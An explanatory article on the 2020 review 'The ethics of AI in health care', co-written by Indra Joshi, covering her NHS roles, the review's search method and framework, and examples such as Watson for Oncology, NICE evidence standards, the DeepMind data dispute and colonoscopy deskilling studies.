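# Indra Joshi's co-authored research on the ethics of artificial intelligence in health care

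## The papers, their authors and how the 2020 review was made

Hospitals and health services use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, predict which patients will get worse and advise on treatment. These programs can make errors that doctors cannot see, and they can work less well for some patients than for others. When a patient is harmed, it can be unclear who is responsible. The ethics of AI in health care is the study of these problems and what developers, hospitals and governments should do about them.

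Indra Joshi, a British doctor, co-wrote several papers in this field while she worked on digital policy for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The best known is *The ethics of AI in health care* (2020), a literature review published in *Social Science & Medicine*. Its authors are Jessica Morley, Caio Machado, Christopher Burr, Josh Cowls, Joshi, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi. They sort ethical problems into three kinds. Epistemic concerns are about whether an algorithm's output is well founded enough to act on. Normative concerns are about fairness and how the technology changes care and the people involved. Traceability concerns are about finding what caused a harm and who is responsible. They then examine how each kind appears at six levels, from the individual patient to society.

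### Joshi's posts and publications

Joshi came to policy from emergency medicine. She told the medical journal EMJ (2021) that working in a busy emergency department helped her understand the health service's different users. In 2016 she became a clinical adviser on digital urgent care at NHS England, and in 2019 she moved to NHSX, the new unit that led digital policy for the service. According to a conference biography from that period, EHFG's *Joshi, Indra*, she oversaw digital health standards, evidence and policy for AI. By February 2020 she was Director of AI, and NHSX's *Regulating AI in health and care* (2020) lists her under that title alongside the Information Commissioner and the director of devices at the medicines regulator.

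Much of her work there went into the NHS AI Lab, which funds AI products for the health service and works with regulators on the rules for them. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, announced £250 million for it on 8 August 2019, as Morley and Floridi recount in *NHS AI Lab*. A later biography, *Dr Indra Joshi*, credits her with creating the Lab in 2020. In 2022 she joined Palantir Technologies, an American data-analysis company, and worked on its health and AI business. All six of the publications that matter here had appeared by then:

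- In December 2018 Greaves, Joshi and colleagues (2018), in *What is an appropriate level of evidence for a digital health intervention?*, took up that question in a comment for *The Lancet*. Joshi is second of six authors.
- In July 2019 the policy journal Eurohealth (2019) carried an article by Morley and Joshi on making policy for AI in health care.
- In October 2019 Joshi and Morley (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, edited a report on how the NHS should govern the technology. Joshi is the first of the two editors. The unit launched the report on 30 October with a blog post, NHSX's *The NHS Artificial Intelligence Lab* (2019).
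- In September 2020 the literature review came out, with Joshi fifth of seven.
- In June 2021 Unsworth, Dillon and colleagues (2021), in *The NICE Evidence Standards Framework for digital health and care technologies*, described guidance from NICE, England's health technology assessor, on how much evidence a digital health product needs. Joshi is thirteenth of fifteen.
- In January 2022 Morley, Murphy and colleagues (2022), in *Governing Data and Artificial Intelligence for Health Care*, reported interviews with policymakers from ten countries and territories. Joshi is fourth of five.

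### What the bylines show

A byline shows that Joshi endorsed a paper, but not which parts of it she wrote. The little other evidence available suggests that others were the main writers. The freely available 2019 version of the review, *The Debate on the Ethics of AI in Health Care*, by Morley, Machado and colleagues (the preprint), credits Morley and Machado with equal shares of the writing and does not break down the other contributions. The 2022 study marks Morley and Murphy as equal contributors and identifies Joshi's four co-authors, by their initials, as the people who searched and read the literature.

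The SSRN record of the preprint, *The Debate on the Ethics of AI in Health Care* (2019), by Morley, Machado and colleagues, lists six authors and omits Joshi. Little can be concluded from this, because the journal article and the reprint in *Ethics, Governance, and Policies in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 collection edited by Floridi, each have seven.

The history of the ideas suggests more clearly that the 2020 review's framework probably did not start with Joshi. Taddeo and Floridi had helped write the 2016 map of algorithm ethics from which the three kinds of concern come, and Floridi had set out the method of levels in 2008. Morley and Floridi alone wrote the updated review in *The Ethics of AI in Health Care* (2024), which kept both the three concerns and the six levels. Joshi may well have shaped what the 2020 review recommends to policymakers.

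According to the preprint, a Microsoft grant and a Google grant partly supported the work of Machado, Taddeo and Floridi, and a British research-council programme also supported Taddeo and Floridi. The authors do not give the size or terms of the company grants. The Google grant is a potential conflict of interest because the preprint discusses the company's influenza forecasts and the dispute over patient data at its subsidiary DeepMind, though the funding did not stop the authors from reporting criticism of both.

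The other interest is Joshi's own, because she was writing about policy that she helped to run. NHS England commissioned the NICE framework and was a member of the group that drew it up. The AI Lab's policy team led the 2022 study. According to NHS England's *Artificial intelligence*, the 2019 report sets out the policy work behind the plans for the Lab. In the preprint, Morley and colleagues cite the *Lancet* comment and the *Eurohealth* article for British measures that they count among "steps in the right direction", though they add that progress is slow. Having an insider among the authors is useful, because people inside a health service know things about regulation that outsiders don't, but it is also a reason to read the praise with some care. That is harder than it should be because the preprint's title page omits Joshi's employer. Her name carries the affiliation number 4, but the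 list of affiliations stops at 3.

### How the authors found the literature

The 2020 article is a mapping review, which sorts existing literature into categories and shows where the gaps are, without weighing the strength of each study. In 2019 the authors had called the same project a systematic review, but the newer label fits better because "systematic review" usually implies a stricter protocol and some check on quality. When Morley and colleagues used a similar method, the scoping review, for the 2022 governance study, they acknowledged that it may include papers because they exist rather than because they are good. The same caution applies to the 2020 review.

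The detail of the search comes from the appendix to the preprint. The authors combined words for the technology (algorithm, artificial intelligence, machine learning) with words for the ethics (fairness, moral, ethics, governance) and with "health". They adapted the list from the one behind the 2016 map. They ran the combinations through five databases, picked out promising titles and downloaded the files they could get. Added up by database, their counts look like this:

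| Database | Search results | Titles selected | Titles downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scopus | 1,164 | 103 | 49 |
| Web of Science | 668 | 45 | 26 |
| PhilPapers | over 1,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Google Scholar | about 922,600 | 35 | 32 |
| PubMed | 34,193 | 37 | 37 |
| Total | | 223 | 147 |

The preprint gives "approximately 147" as the number of papers suitable for analysis, which is exactly the number downloaded. This is a little odd, because Scopus, Web of Science and PubMed index many of the same journals, so removing duplicates should shorten the combined list. Perhaps the authors removed them before counting. That would account for some of the 76 titles, about a third of the total, that they selected but never downloaded. They also mention that they could not get every file, so a paper could have been left out because it was behind a paywall.

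The published abstract gives a total of 156. Morley and colleagues added some papers while writing the preprint, and further additions of this kind may explain the difference. They also followed up references and included case studies they came across in their reading, such as the DeepMind dispute. This probably improved the discussion, but it also means that another team could not repeat the search and arrive at the same set.

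The authors admit some of the review's limits. They read only in English, and they accept that they will have missed issues discussed in Spanish-speaking countries or in China. They left out anything written before 2014 and looked at only the first 500 Google Scholar results by relevance. One Google Scholar query returned 716,000 results, so the selection depended a good deal on the search engine's ranking. They give no comparable rule for PubMed, where they took 37 titles from more than 34,000 results. For one PhilPapers query with over a thousand results, the columns for titles contain only dashes. "Governance" is on the list of search words but in none of the queries they print.

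*SHIFTing artificial intelligence to be responsible in healthcare* (Siala and Wang, 2022), a later review in the same journal, covered 253 articles from 2000 to 2020 and followed PRISMA, a standard for reporting how reviewers screen papers. The earlier starting date matters because doctors and philosophers were arguing about computer diagnosis long before 2014, and a search that starts in that year will make some of their concerns seem more recent than they are.

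### The map, the levels and the grid

The rows of the review's grid come from a map that Brent Mittelstadt and four colleagues, including Taddeo and Floridi, published in 2016. The map lists six concerns about algorithms of all kinds. They are easier to tell apart with an invented case, in which a program reads a chest scan and reports an 80 per cent chance of cancer.

Three of the concerns are epistemic. The evidence is *inconclusive*, because the output is a probability and rarely shows causation. It is *inscrutable* if the doctor cannot find out which data the program learned from, or what in the scan produced the figure. It is *misguided* if the training scans were poor or came from a different kind of patient, since an output can only be as reliable and neutral as its data. Two more concerns are normative. *Unfair outcomes* arise if the program affects one group more than another, for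 example by missing more cancers in women. *Transformative effects* are changes in how people see and organise things. For example, the clinic may come to treat its patients as risk scores. The last concern, which the preprint calls "overarching", is *traceability*. If the program misses a cancer, it may be hard to find the fault or to tell whether the programmer, the hospital or the doctor is responsible.

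Morley and colleagues first searched the literature for a medical example of each of the six concerns on the map, then reread it to see how each concern changed from level to level. They had these categories before they began reading, so the division of ethical issues into epistemic, normative and traceability concerns did not come from the 156 papers, although the published abstract presents it as a finding. This method could establish that each category has medical cases, but it was less likely to uncover a seventh kind of problem. For the literature in the 2022 study, Morley and colleagues drew their categories from the papers as they read.

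The columns are levels of abstraction, a term from computer science. A level of abstraction is a standpoint from which some features of a system are visible and others are not. In the preprint's example, a buyer, an architect, a city planner and a plumber look at the same house and each notices different things. None of these views is wrong, and none has to rank above the others. The authors chose six levels for health care: individual, interpersonal (chiefly patient and clinician), group (a family or a population), institutional, sectoral and societal. They chose these because they thought earlier research had looked too narrowly at effects on individuals.

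The levels run from small to large and mostly differ in who bears the harm, whereas the buyer and the plumber looking at the house differ in what they want to know. The authors say that the levels may overlap, and they do not count them consistently. The preprint has six in some places and five in others, and its conclusion leaves out the sectoral level. The published abstract gives the number as six but combines the last two as "societal or sectoral". The six can be grouped as individual, relational (interpersonal and group) and systemic (the rest), but the authors do not use this grouping.

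The preprint's grid has eighteen cells, in three rows and six columns. In the epistemic row, a misdiagnosis at the individual level becomes misdiagnosis at scale at the group level and wasted money at the institutional level. The grid's main use is that it helps a policymaker who has thought about the patient to consider the hospital and the public budget too. But it reduces the map's six concerns to three rows, so a cell does not show whether the problem was inconclusive, inscrutable or misguided evidence. Two of the traceability cells only refer the reader to a third. The cells also give no counts of papers, which is a real weakness in a mapping review because the reader cannot tell a topic with many papers from one that rests on a single article.

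The exclusions are the least satisfactory part of the method. The authors wanted problems specific to AI, so they left out those common to all digital health. The preprint lists eleven, including data sharing and privacy, surveillance, consent, patient safety and evidence of efficacy. The published abstract gives five of them as examples, including data sharing, surveillance and consent. Yet these three also appear in the preprint's grid. Surveillance is in the normative row at the individual level, next to the "undermining of consent practices" at the interpersonal level. Excessively broad data sharing between public and private bodies is in the epistemic row at the sectoral level.

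It would be reasonable to drop a paper about consent in general and keep one about how algorithms affect consent, because AI needs a great deal of data and can make an old problem worse. The authors don't state such a rule, though, and it would be hard to apply to a paper that deals with both. Whatever rule they followed, the papers that discuss privacy, consent and surveillance at most length were the most likely to be excluded. The short entries for these topics in the grid therefore don't show how large the problems are in medical AI, or how much others have written about them.

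## Epistemic concerns: can the evidence behind a medical algorithm be trusted?

Much of the enthusiasm for medical AI comes from a belief that algorithms decide more objectively than doctors do. Morley and colleagues think people put too much faith in this belief, though they grant that it has some basis because a program can take in far more data about a patient than a clinician can. Developers often train programs on small samples, and the programs then learn chance patterns in the sample along with real signs of disease, which statisticians call overfitting. Researchers often cannot reproduce the results, and a program that does well in one hospital may do badly in the next. Someone, possibly a powerful company, also has to decide what counts as healthy.

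### Three defects in the evidence

The evidence behind a medical algorithm can be inconclusive, because the output is only probable; inscrutable, because the doctor cannot see its basis; or misguided, because the data were poor or wrong for the patient. A program can have one of these defects without the others. A developer could publish all of a program's code and training data, and the program might still be wrong for patients whom the data left out. Another program might be trained on data that suit its patients and still be wrong about one in ten of them.

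Morley and colleagues illustrate inconclusive evidence with a smartwatch that takes an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and wrongly reports an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia. They suggest that the watch may read the wearer's heartbeat badly, for example because of their skin colour, or that its normal range may be wrong for them. But both are examples of misguided evidence, because the device does not suit the wearer. Evidence is inconclusive when even a watch that suited everybody would still raise some false alarms. The skin-colour example also does not quite fit, because the news report they cite is about heart rate, which most wearables measure by shining light into the skin, and an ECG does not use light.

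Joshi and her co-authors illustrate inscrutable evidence with a hospital program that recommends a treatment without making clear why. Staff cannot check whether it relied on data that do not apply to the patient, or whether a bug is making it prescribe too much or too little.

In early 2019 two British public bodies asked citizens' juries how much it matters that a program can explain its decisions if it is usually right. In the two medical scenarios, diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, the jurors strongly preferred accuracy to explanation. Morley and colleagues suspect that the urgency of those scenarios influenced the answer, and that people might choose differently for routine illness. An explanation can also help a doctor notice when a usually accurate program is wrong about a particular patient.

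### Watson for Oncology in China

Morley and colleagues' example of misguided evidence is Watson for Oncology, an IBM program for cancer doctors. They write that hospitals in China used it widely for "diagnosis" by image recognition, that its training data were mainly Western, and that it gave poorer results for Chinese patients than for Western ones. They cite *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018). That study supports the general worry, since Watson had learned from test cases and experts at an American cancer centre, but not the rest of the description.

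Watson was used in the study to rate treatments, not to diagnose patients. A senior doctor at a hospital in Hunan typed in the details of patients with lung cancer, without knowing which treatment each had received. Watson then sorted the possible treatments into recommended, for consideration and not recommended. It could not handle 33 of the 182 patients. For the other 149, Liu and colleagues compared Watson's ratings with the treatments the hospital's specialists had chosen. Watson had rated the chosen treatment as recommended or for consideration in 98 cases, or 65.8 per cent.

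The study had no Western patients. Liu and colleagues compared their result with a figure of 96.4 per cent from a conference abstract, but they cite a study in Thailand. They also could not tell whether patients would have done worse on Watson's advice, because the hospital had already treated everyone in its own way.

Two differences accounted for 41 of the 51 disagreements. The hospital gave chemotherapy and radiotherapy one after the other, where Watson advised giving them together, and it used two Chinese drugs, icotinib and Endostar, where Watson advised others. If Watson had allowed for both differences, agreement would have reached 93.2 per cent. Liu and colleagues say the hospital gave the treatments separately because Chinese patients often tolerate the combination less well. The choice of drugs looks more like local practice. The disagreements alone do not show whether Watson or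 the hospital was right.

A clearer example in the same study is a patient who had both lung cancer and active tuberculosis. Watson took no account of the tuberculosis, and the standard treatment it recommended could have made the infection spread fast enough to kill the patient. The doctors treated the tuberculosis first. Watson's recommendations were not especially hard to interpret, because it listed the published evidence for each one, so a doctor could judge whether that evidence applied to the case.

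Later research on Watson has the same limit, because it measures how often the program agrees with doctors. That is a poor substitute for knowing whether patients get better, since a program that always agrees with doctors repeats their mistakes. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology and clinical practice*, found that an updated version agreed with doctors in Beijing in 73.3 per cent of 165 cases of advanced lung cancer. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies of agreement with 2,463 patients.

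### Why most alarms can be false

An invented example shows how an accurate device can still give inconclusive evidence. Suppose that 100,000 people wear a watch that checks for arrhythmia, and that 1,000 of them (1 per cent) have the condition. The watch has a sensitivity of 95 per cent, meaning that it detects 95 per cent of the people with arrhythmia, and a specificity of 98 per cent, meaning that it correctly clears 98 per cent of the people without it.

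The watch raises an alarm for 950 of the 1,000 people with an arrhythmia and misses 50. It also raises an alarm for 2 per cent of the 99,000 healthy wearers, which is 1,980 people. Only 950 of the 2,930 alarms, about 32 per cent, are right. In general:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the proportion of people who have the condition. In the table, only one figure changes at a time, and the number of people stays at 100,000.

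| Invented case | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% have an arrhythmia, specificity 98% | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 1% have an arrhythmia, specificity 95% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 20% have an arrhythmia, specificity 98% | 19,000 | 1,600 | 92% |

The last row might describe patients whom a heart clinic already suspects of having the condition. The maker of the watch could truthfully advertise the same sensitivity and specificity to them as to the group in the first row, but an alarm would be much more likely to be correct for the clinic's patients. If everyone in the first group treated an alarm as a reason for a proper test, the group would come to little harm, though 1,980 healthy people would need that test.

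The middle row shows how misguided evidence can make alarms less reliable for some wearers. If specificity were lower, at 95 per cent, only for wearers the developers had neglected in testing, an alarm would be half as likely to be right for them as for others, and they would have no way of knowing.

### From one patient to the public budget

For individual patients, the harm is a wrong or missed diagnosis. It can come from a wearable device, or from a doctor who accepts a program's answer without questioning it. Morley and colleagues add that doctors who rely on such programs may lose the skill to spot errors.

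Doctors who rely too heavily on what a program can measure may give less weight to what patients tell them, which could weaken patients' trust. This is a particular concern in psychiatry. Liu and colleagues expect the opposite in China, where many patients suspect doctors of overtreating them. They think patients there may see a program as fair because it has no interests of its own. Neither group of authors measured trust, so the question remains open, and the answer may well differ between countries.

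The argument about scale is stronger. A doctor's mistake affects one patient at a time, and a colleague may correct it, whereas a faulty algorithm can give thousands of people the same wrong diagnosis. A developer can correct the fault everywhere with one update, but only once someone has found it.

Morley and colleagues illustrate the effect on institutions and society with Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from online searches. Its first algorithm gave a distorted picture of the disease in the United States. They reason that a government relying on such figures could pay for vaccination campaigns where nobody needed them, or frighten tourists away from a region and so reduce the money available for health care. They infer these harms from the forecasting error and do not name a government that caused either. They think the danger is greater in a health system that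 constantly adjusts itself to its own data.

### Evidence in proportion to risk

One remedy is to require good evidence before a health service buys a product. But trials are slow and expensive, and a developer may change an app several times before a trial ends. Greaves and colleagues, including Joshi, addressed this in their *Lancet* comment. According to Healthcare Economist's *What evidence does NHS need for reimbursement of digital health technologies?*, their main principle was that the evidence required should be proportional to the risk to the patient. They were open to newer trial designs that suit software, such as those that randomise the same patients more than once. But they wrote that "there should be no lowering of the quality bar", and wanted developers to fix their analysis plans in advance and publish all their results.

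The comment accompanied the first version of the Evidence Standards Framework, which NICE put online in December 2018. Unsworth and colleagues report that the working group's literature search produced 4,877 results and eight existing frameworks close to what NHS England wanted, but none of the eight set standards that a product had to meet. The group then held 13 workshops between June and December 2018. More than 150 people from 95 organisations took part, including companies, universities, private insurers and the commissioners who buy care for the NHS. Some commenters on the draft complained of a lack of patient and public engagement.

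The framework sorts products by what they do, using ten functional categories in three tiers. These are the tiers as NICE named them in April 2021:

| Tier | Functional categories | Minimum evidence of effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A: System impact | System service | Support from professionals, a successful UK pilot, satisfied users |
| B: Understanding and communicating | Inform; health diaries; communicate | As for A, plus reliable health information and continuing data on use and value |
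| C: Interventions | Preventative behaviour change; self-manage; treat; active monitoring; calculate; diagnose | As for B, plus studies that compare the product with an alternative |

The strictest requirements in the top tier apply to products that treat, actively monitor, calculate or diagnose. The developer needs at least one high-quality experimental or quasi-experimental study. (A quasi-experimental study compares groups without assigning people to them at random.) The study must show that the product improves a relevant outcome, such as diagnostic accuracy, symptoms or quality of life, compared with the care patients would otherwise get. The best-practice standard is a randomised trial in a setting relevant to the UK. Buyers should look for that standard if the users are vulnerable, a failure could do serious harm or the cost is very high.

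The review's own cases would fall into different tiers of the framework. A watch that only keeps a record for its wearer is a health diary, in Tier B, while one that diagnoses arrhythmia belongs in Tier C. But the framework is for products that the health service buys, and Unsworth and colleagues accept that it is less relevant to those that people buy for themselves, so the smartwatch could fall outside it entirely. Watson would be in Tier C, where agreement with local doctors is not among the listed outcomes. A forecasting tool like Google Flu Trends would probably be in Tier A, which has the lightest standards, although NICE also asks for fuller economic analysis as the sums at stake increase.

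### Which defects a comparative study can catch

A good comparative study is the best way to address inconclusive evidence. It measures the product's error rates and, if the researchers follow the patients for long enough, shows whether the product's results lead to better care. The patients need to resemble the people who will use the product. In the invented example, a trial in the heart clinic would make the watch look far more useful than it would be for the general public.

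Trials catch misguided evidence only some of the time. A British trial of Watson would probably have exposed a mismatch with British practice. But an average can hide a failure in a small group. If specificity were 95 per cent for a tenth of the watch's wearers and 98 per cent for everyone else, the overall figure would be 97.7 per cent, and few readers would notice the problem. Researchers have to report the groups separately, and they need enough people in each.

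A trial can show that patients do better when a program is used, but not why the program gave a particular answer, so it does little about inscrutable evidence. Some would reply that evidence of benefit is enough, since doctors prescribe drugs that work in ways nobody fully understands. That is a good argument when the program hasn't changed since the trial and the patient is similar to those who took part, but it is weaker otherwise.

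### Adaptive algorithms and the framework in 2026

NICE's original instructions excluded adaptive algorithms, which keep changing while they are in use. The framework covered AI products with fixed algorithms, including those that developers update from time to time. Unsworth and colleagues called the exclusion a limitation and expected NICE to remove it. *Building an evidence standards framework for artificial intelligence-enabled digital health technologies* (Unsworth, Wolfram and colleagues, 2022), a comment that Joshi did not co-author, discussed extending the framework to AI.

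NICE brought adaptive algorithms in with its revision of August 2022. The current text of NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018) has 21 standards and replaces the ten functional categories with eight. Several of the standards deal with weaknesses that a single trial leaves open:

- Companies should describe the data that they used for training and testing, including the mix of people in them and how well it matches the intended patients.
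- A hospital may first run a program in "silent mode", so that staff can see how it performs on local patients before anyone uses its output in their care.
- The company and the buyer should agree how to measure performance over time, and how to detect a decline for particular groups.

The first two are checks for misguided evidence, and the third is for a program that gets worse after purchase. NICE asks less about inscrutable evidence. Companies should explain what the outputs mean and the product's limitations, but do not have to explain the result for an individual patient.

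The revision seems easier on developers in one respect, since a study of a diagnostic product's accuracy or agreement with current practice may now be acceptable. NICE warns that accuracy alone does not show that a test is useful, and that companies may need to link accuracy results to research on what happens to patients afterwards. The framework is also voluntary, so buyers can ignore it.

NICE's *Digital health* page directs developers to the framework. NICE expected to review it every year, but the latest revision listed in NICE's *Update information* is from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. None of the framework's standards is specifically about language models. The general standards on accuracy, monitoring and training data would apply to a medical chatbot, but a buyer would have to work out how to test a product that can answer the same question differently each time.

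The evidence that Tier C calls for is also often missing. *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies* (2026), a review for a health economics conference, found that the most common essential gap was in evidence of effectiveness, at 56 per cent (15 instances). Studies either lacked an adequate comparison with standard care or did not run for long enough, partly because many of the products were at an early stage.

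NICE now has a route for such products called early-use assessment. *Learning While Using* (2026), an analysis for the same conference, describes this as "managed adoption", in which a product can gain conditional approval while its developer collects the missing evidence, if the NHS can safely manage the uncertainty. This is a reasonable response to slow trials, but it means some patients will use a product before anyone knows how well it works.

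NICE's judgements are also starting to matter more. In February 2026 its chief executive said that the NHS would begin to pay for proven digital tools consistently across the service, according to HTN's *NICE launches national health tech access programme to support tech roll out* (2026). In December NICE's draft guidance recommended five AI tools for finding prostate cancer, according to Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026). National adoption exposes more patients to a tool's errors as well as its benefits, so the case for checking tools after approval is stronger than it was in 2018. National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* reports that the government is introducing monitoring of AI medical devices throughout their working lives.

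## Normative concerns and traceability: unfair results, changed care and responsibility for harm

Good evidence can make a medical algorithm more reliable, but it doesn't settle whether the algorithm's effects are fair, how it changes care or who should be responsible for the harm it causes.

### Unfair outcomes

Morley and colleagues use a definition under which any effect, good or bad, is unfair if it falls more on one group than another. This is too broad, because a breast-screening program affects women more than men and few people would call it unfair. In their more useful example, an algorithm learns to prioritize the patients it predicts will do best, and this turns out to discriminate against people from Black and minority ethnic communities.

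Results can be unfair even if every prediction is right. Suppose that 200 patients will die without a treatment and a hospital can treat only 100 of them. Half of the 200 come from a rich district, where the treatment saves 80 per cent of patients, and half come from a poor district, where it saves 60 per cent because people reach hospital later. A program predicts these chances exactly, and the hospital treats the patients with the best chances first. All 100 places go to the rich district, and 80 people survive. If the hospital divided the places equally, 70 would survive, 40 from the rich district and 30 from the poor one.

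Some people would accept the first of these two policies because it saves ten more lives, and others would object that it penalises patients for the poor care they have already had. The program's evidence is sound, so the disagreement is purely about justice and could not be resolved with more data.

If a program misses one cancer in ten in every group, its errors are an epistemic problem, but they are not unfair by the preprint's definition, because no group fares worse. Equal error rates do not guarantee equal results, however. If arrhythmia were rare in one ethnic group and common in another, the invented watch could be equally accurate for both, yet about a third of its alarms would be right in the first group and more than nine in ten in the second.

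Biased training data fit both rows of the grid. Morley and colleagues point out that there are more trial data on white men than on almost any other group, so an algorithm could make much poorer predictions for younger black women, for example. The data are misguided evidence, and the worse care that results is an unfair outcome. To separate the two, one can ask whether better data would remove the harm. Better data would probably remove the harm to the younger black women, so the developer should collect some. The patients in the poor district would still be harmed unless the hospital changed its rule.

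### How AI changes care

Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, distinguish consequences of a technology that matter under existing moral standards, such as errors and bias, from those that change the standards. Mechanical ventilation, for instance, helped to change how people understand death. This distinction makes it easier to recognise transformative effects, the changes in how people see and organise care.

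The preprint's example is a health app whose users lose some privacy and autonomy because they cannot see what data it collects or how it turns that data into advice. This effect is of the ordinary kind because it is a harm by existing standards. The effect would be transformative if patients stopped expecting to have a say.

Morley and colleagues argue that AI changes care by joining some things and separating others:

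- It joins patients to their data, so that a clinic comes to treat a patient as a genetic profile, a set of blood results and a list of allergies.
- It rejoins research and practice, which American research ethics had kept apart since the 1970s, because a health system that learns from its own data studies its patients as it treats them.
- It separates the doctor from the place where the patient is, for example through online consultations.

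Online consultations are a weak example, since a video call needs no algorithm and the authors meant to leave out problems common to all digital health. The link between research and practice is more important, because a patient who agrees to treatment has not necessarily agreed to take part in a study.

Morley and colleagues expect these changes to reduce patients' autonomy. To challenge a recommendation, a patient would need to understand the data and the process behind it. Most people lack the knowledge to do this, and even those who have it, including doctors, cannot do so because the algorithm is opaque. In extreme cases, patients might lose confidence in their right to refuse treatment. Corfmat, Martineau and Régis (2025), in *High-reward, high-risk technologies?*, agree that opaque systems can erode autonomy, but add that wider access to AI can also strengthen it. Morley and colleagues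 also allow for this, describing well-designed algorithms as companions that give patient and doctor the same information.

Researchers have not focused much on this question. In *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI*, Martinho, Sobreiro and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 187 studies from 2020 to 2025 to one main ethical category. Transparency accounted for about a third of the studies, patient autonomy for 8.6 per cent, and changes to the medical profession for between 1 and 2 per cent (the paper gives two figures). An article filed under transparency may well discuss autonomy too, so the counts reflect only what authors chose to emphasise.

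AI can also harm groups. A program that sorts people by genetic risk may leave out those who don't fit the pattern, and an insurer could use the program's categories to discriminate.

### Triage, patient data and the public's say

The main example of a change in values in this research is a program that decides which patients go to intensive care. Because beds are scarce, doctors now choose between patients with the aim of doing the most good for the most people. They weigh each patient's chance of survival and follow the law and professional rules, but their own experience and values also influence the decision. A program would add the values embedded in its code. If many hospitals used it, the whole health system could become "overfitted" to one set of values that society does not share.

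Variation between doctors gives some protection against this, because no single doctor's view decides every case, but it also means that a patient's chance of a bed may depend on who is on duty. A program could at least apply a rule that the public had seen and debated, which is difficult with a consultant's unspoken judgement. The case therefore supports openness about the rule more than keeping programs out of triage, and Morley and colleagues ask for a transparent process that involves the public.

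The authors' example of how to involve the public is the citizens' juries that the Information Commissioner's Office and the National Institute for Health Research ran in 2019. The juries considered two medical scenarios and two from criminal justice, and in the medical ones they preferred accuracy to explanation. The authors doubt that this preference extends to routine care, but they take the juries as proof that consultation is feasible. The juries did not address the problem in the triage case, because someone who wants the most accurate prediction of survival may still think that the patient with the lower chance should sometimes get the bed.

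A dispute over patient records at the Royal Free, a London hospital, raised the question of who gains from medical AI. The hospital had passed records to DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, for an app that helped clinicians monitor acute kidney injury. The two sides disagreed about two things:

| Question | The critics, Julia Powles and Hal Hodson | DeepMind's representatives |
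|---|---|---|
| Did the hospital share too much? | The data went far beyond what the stated purpose required | Clinicians had defined the data in the app and were using them for direct care |
| Did the company gain an unfair lead? | It could build new tools from data that the public had generated and others could not get, so future advances might come only on its terms | The claim was "unevidenced and untrue", and the Information Commissioner agreed with the company |

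The dispute over the amount of data was partly about different sets of data. DeepMind defended the data that the app processed, while Powles and Hodson objected to the data that the hospital transferred, and repeated in their reply that the transfer was broader than kidney care needed. The second question is about the future and is harder to settle. Even if every record had been necessary for care, the company could still have gained an advantage over other developers. Morley and colleagues do not take a side, but they think the general risk deserves caution even when the sharing is lawful.

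### Evidence on deskilling

The prediction that clinicians will lose skills is easier to test. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced a program that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on they used it only on some days.

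The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the program. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

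The doctors may have become less attentive when working without AI, but the patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether the later patients who went without AI were selected purely at random. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

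In the study's later period, doctors who used the program found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. This was also below the original rate, though the difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look good in trials partly because doctors in the comparison group have got worse. But both later figures would also be low if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

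Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The Norwegian study counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

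| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, so their result is less certain. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss of skill could be temporary.

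The evidence for deskilling is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. Even a temporary loss of skill would matter in a hospital that uses AI every day, because its doctors would be less able to work without the software if it failed.

### The traceability argument

Morley and colleagues' argument about responsibility has four steps:

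1. Many people and organisations build, supply and use a medical AI tool.
2. Outsiders cannot see how the algorithm works or what each party contributed.
3. So when the tool harms a patient, nobody can locate the fault.
4. So the blame falls on whoever is most visible.

Several parties can clearly contribute to a single medical AI system. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* describes a diagnostic tool that one company develops for a hospital, while another supplies the underlying model, a third prepares data and others write the surrounding software.

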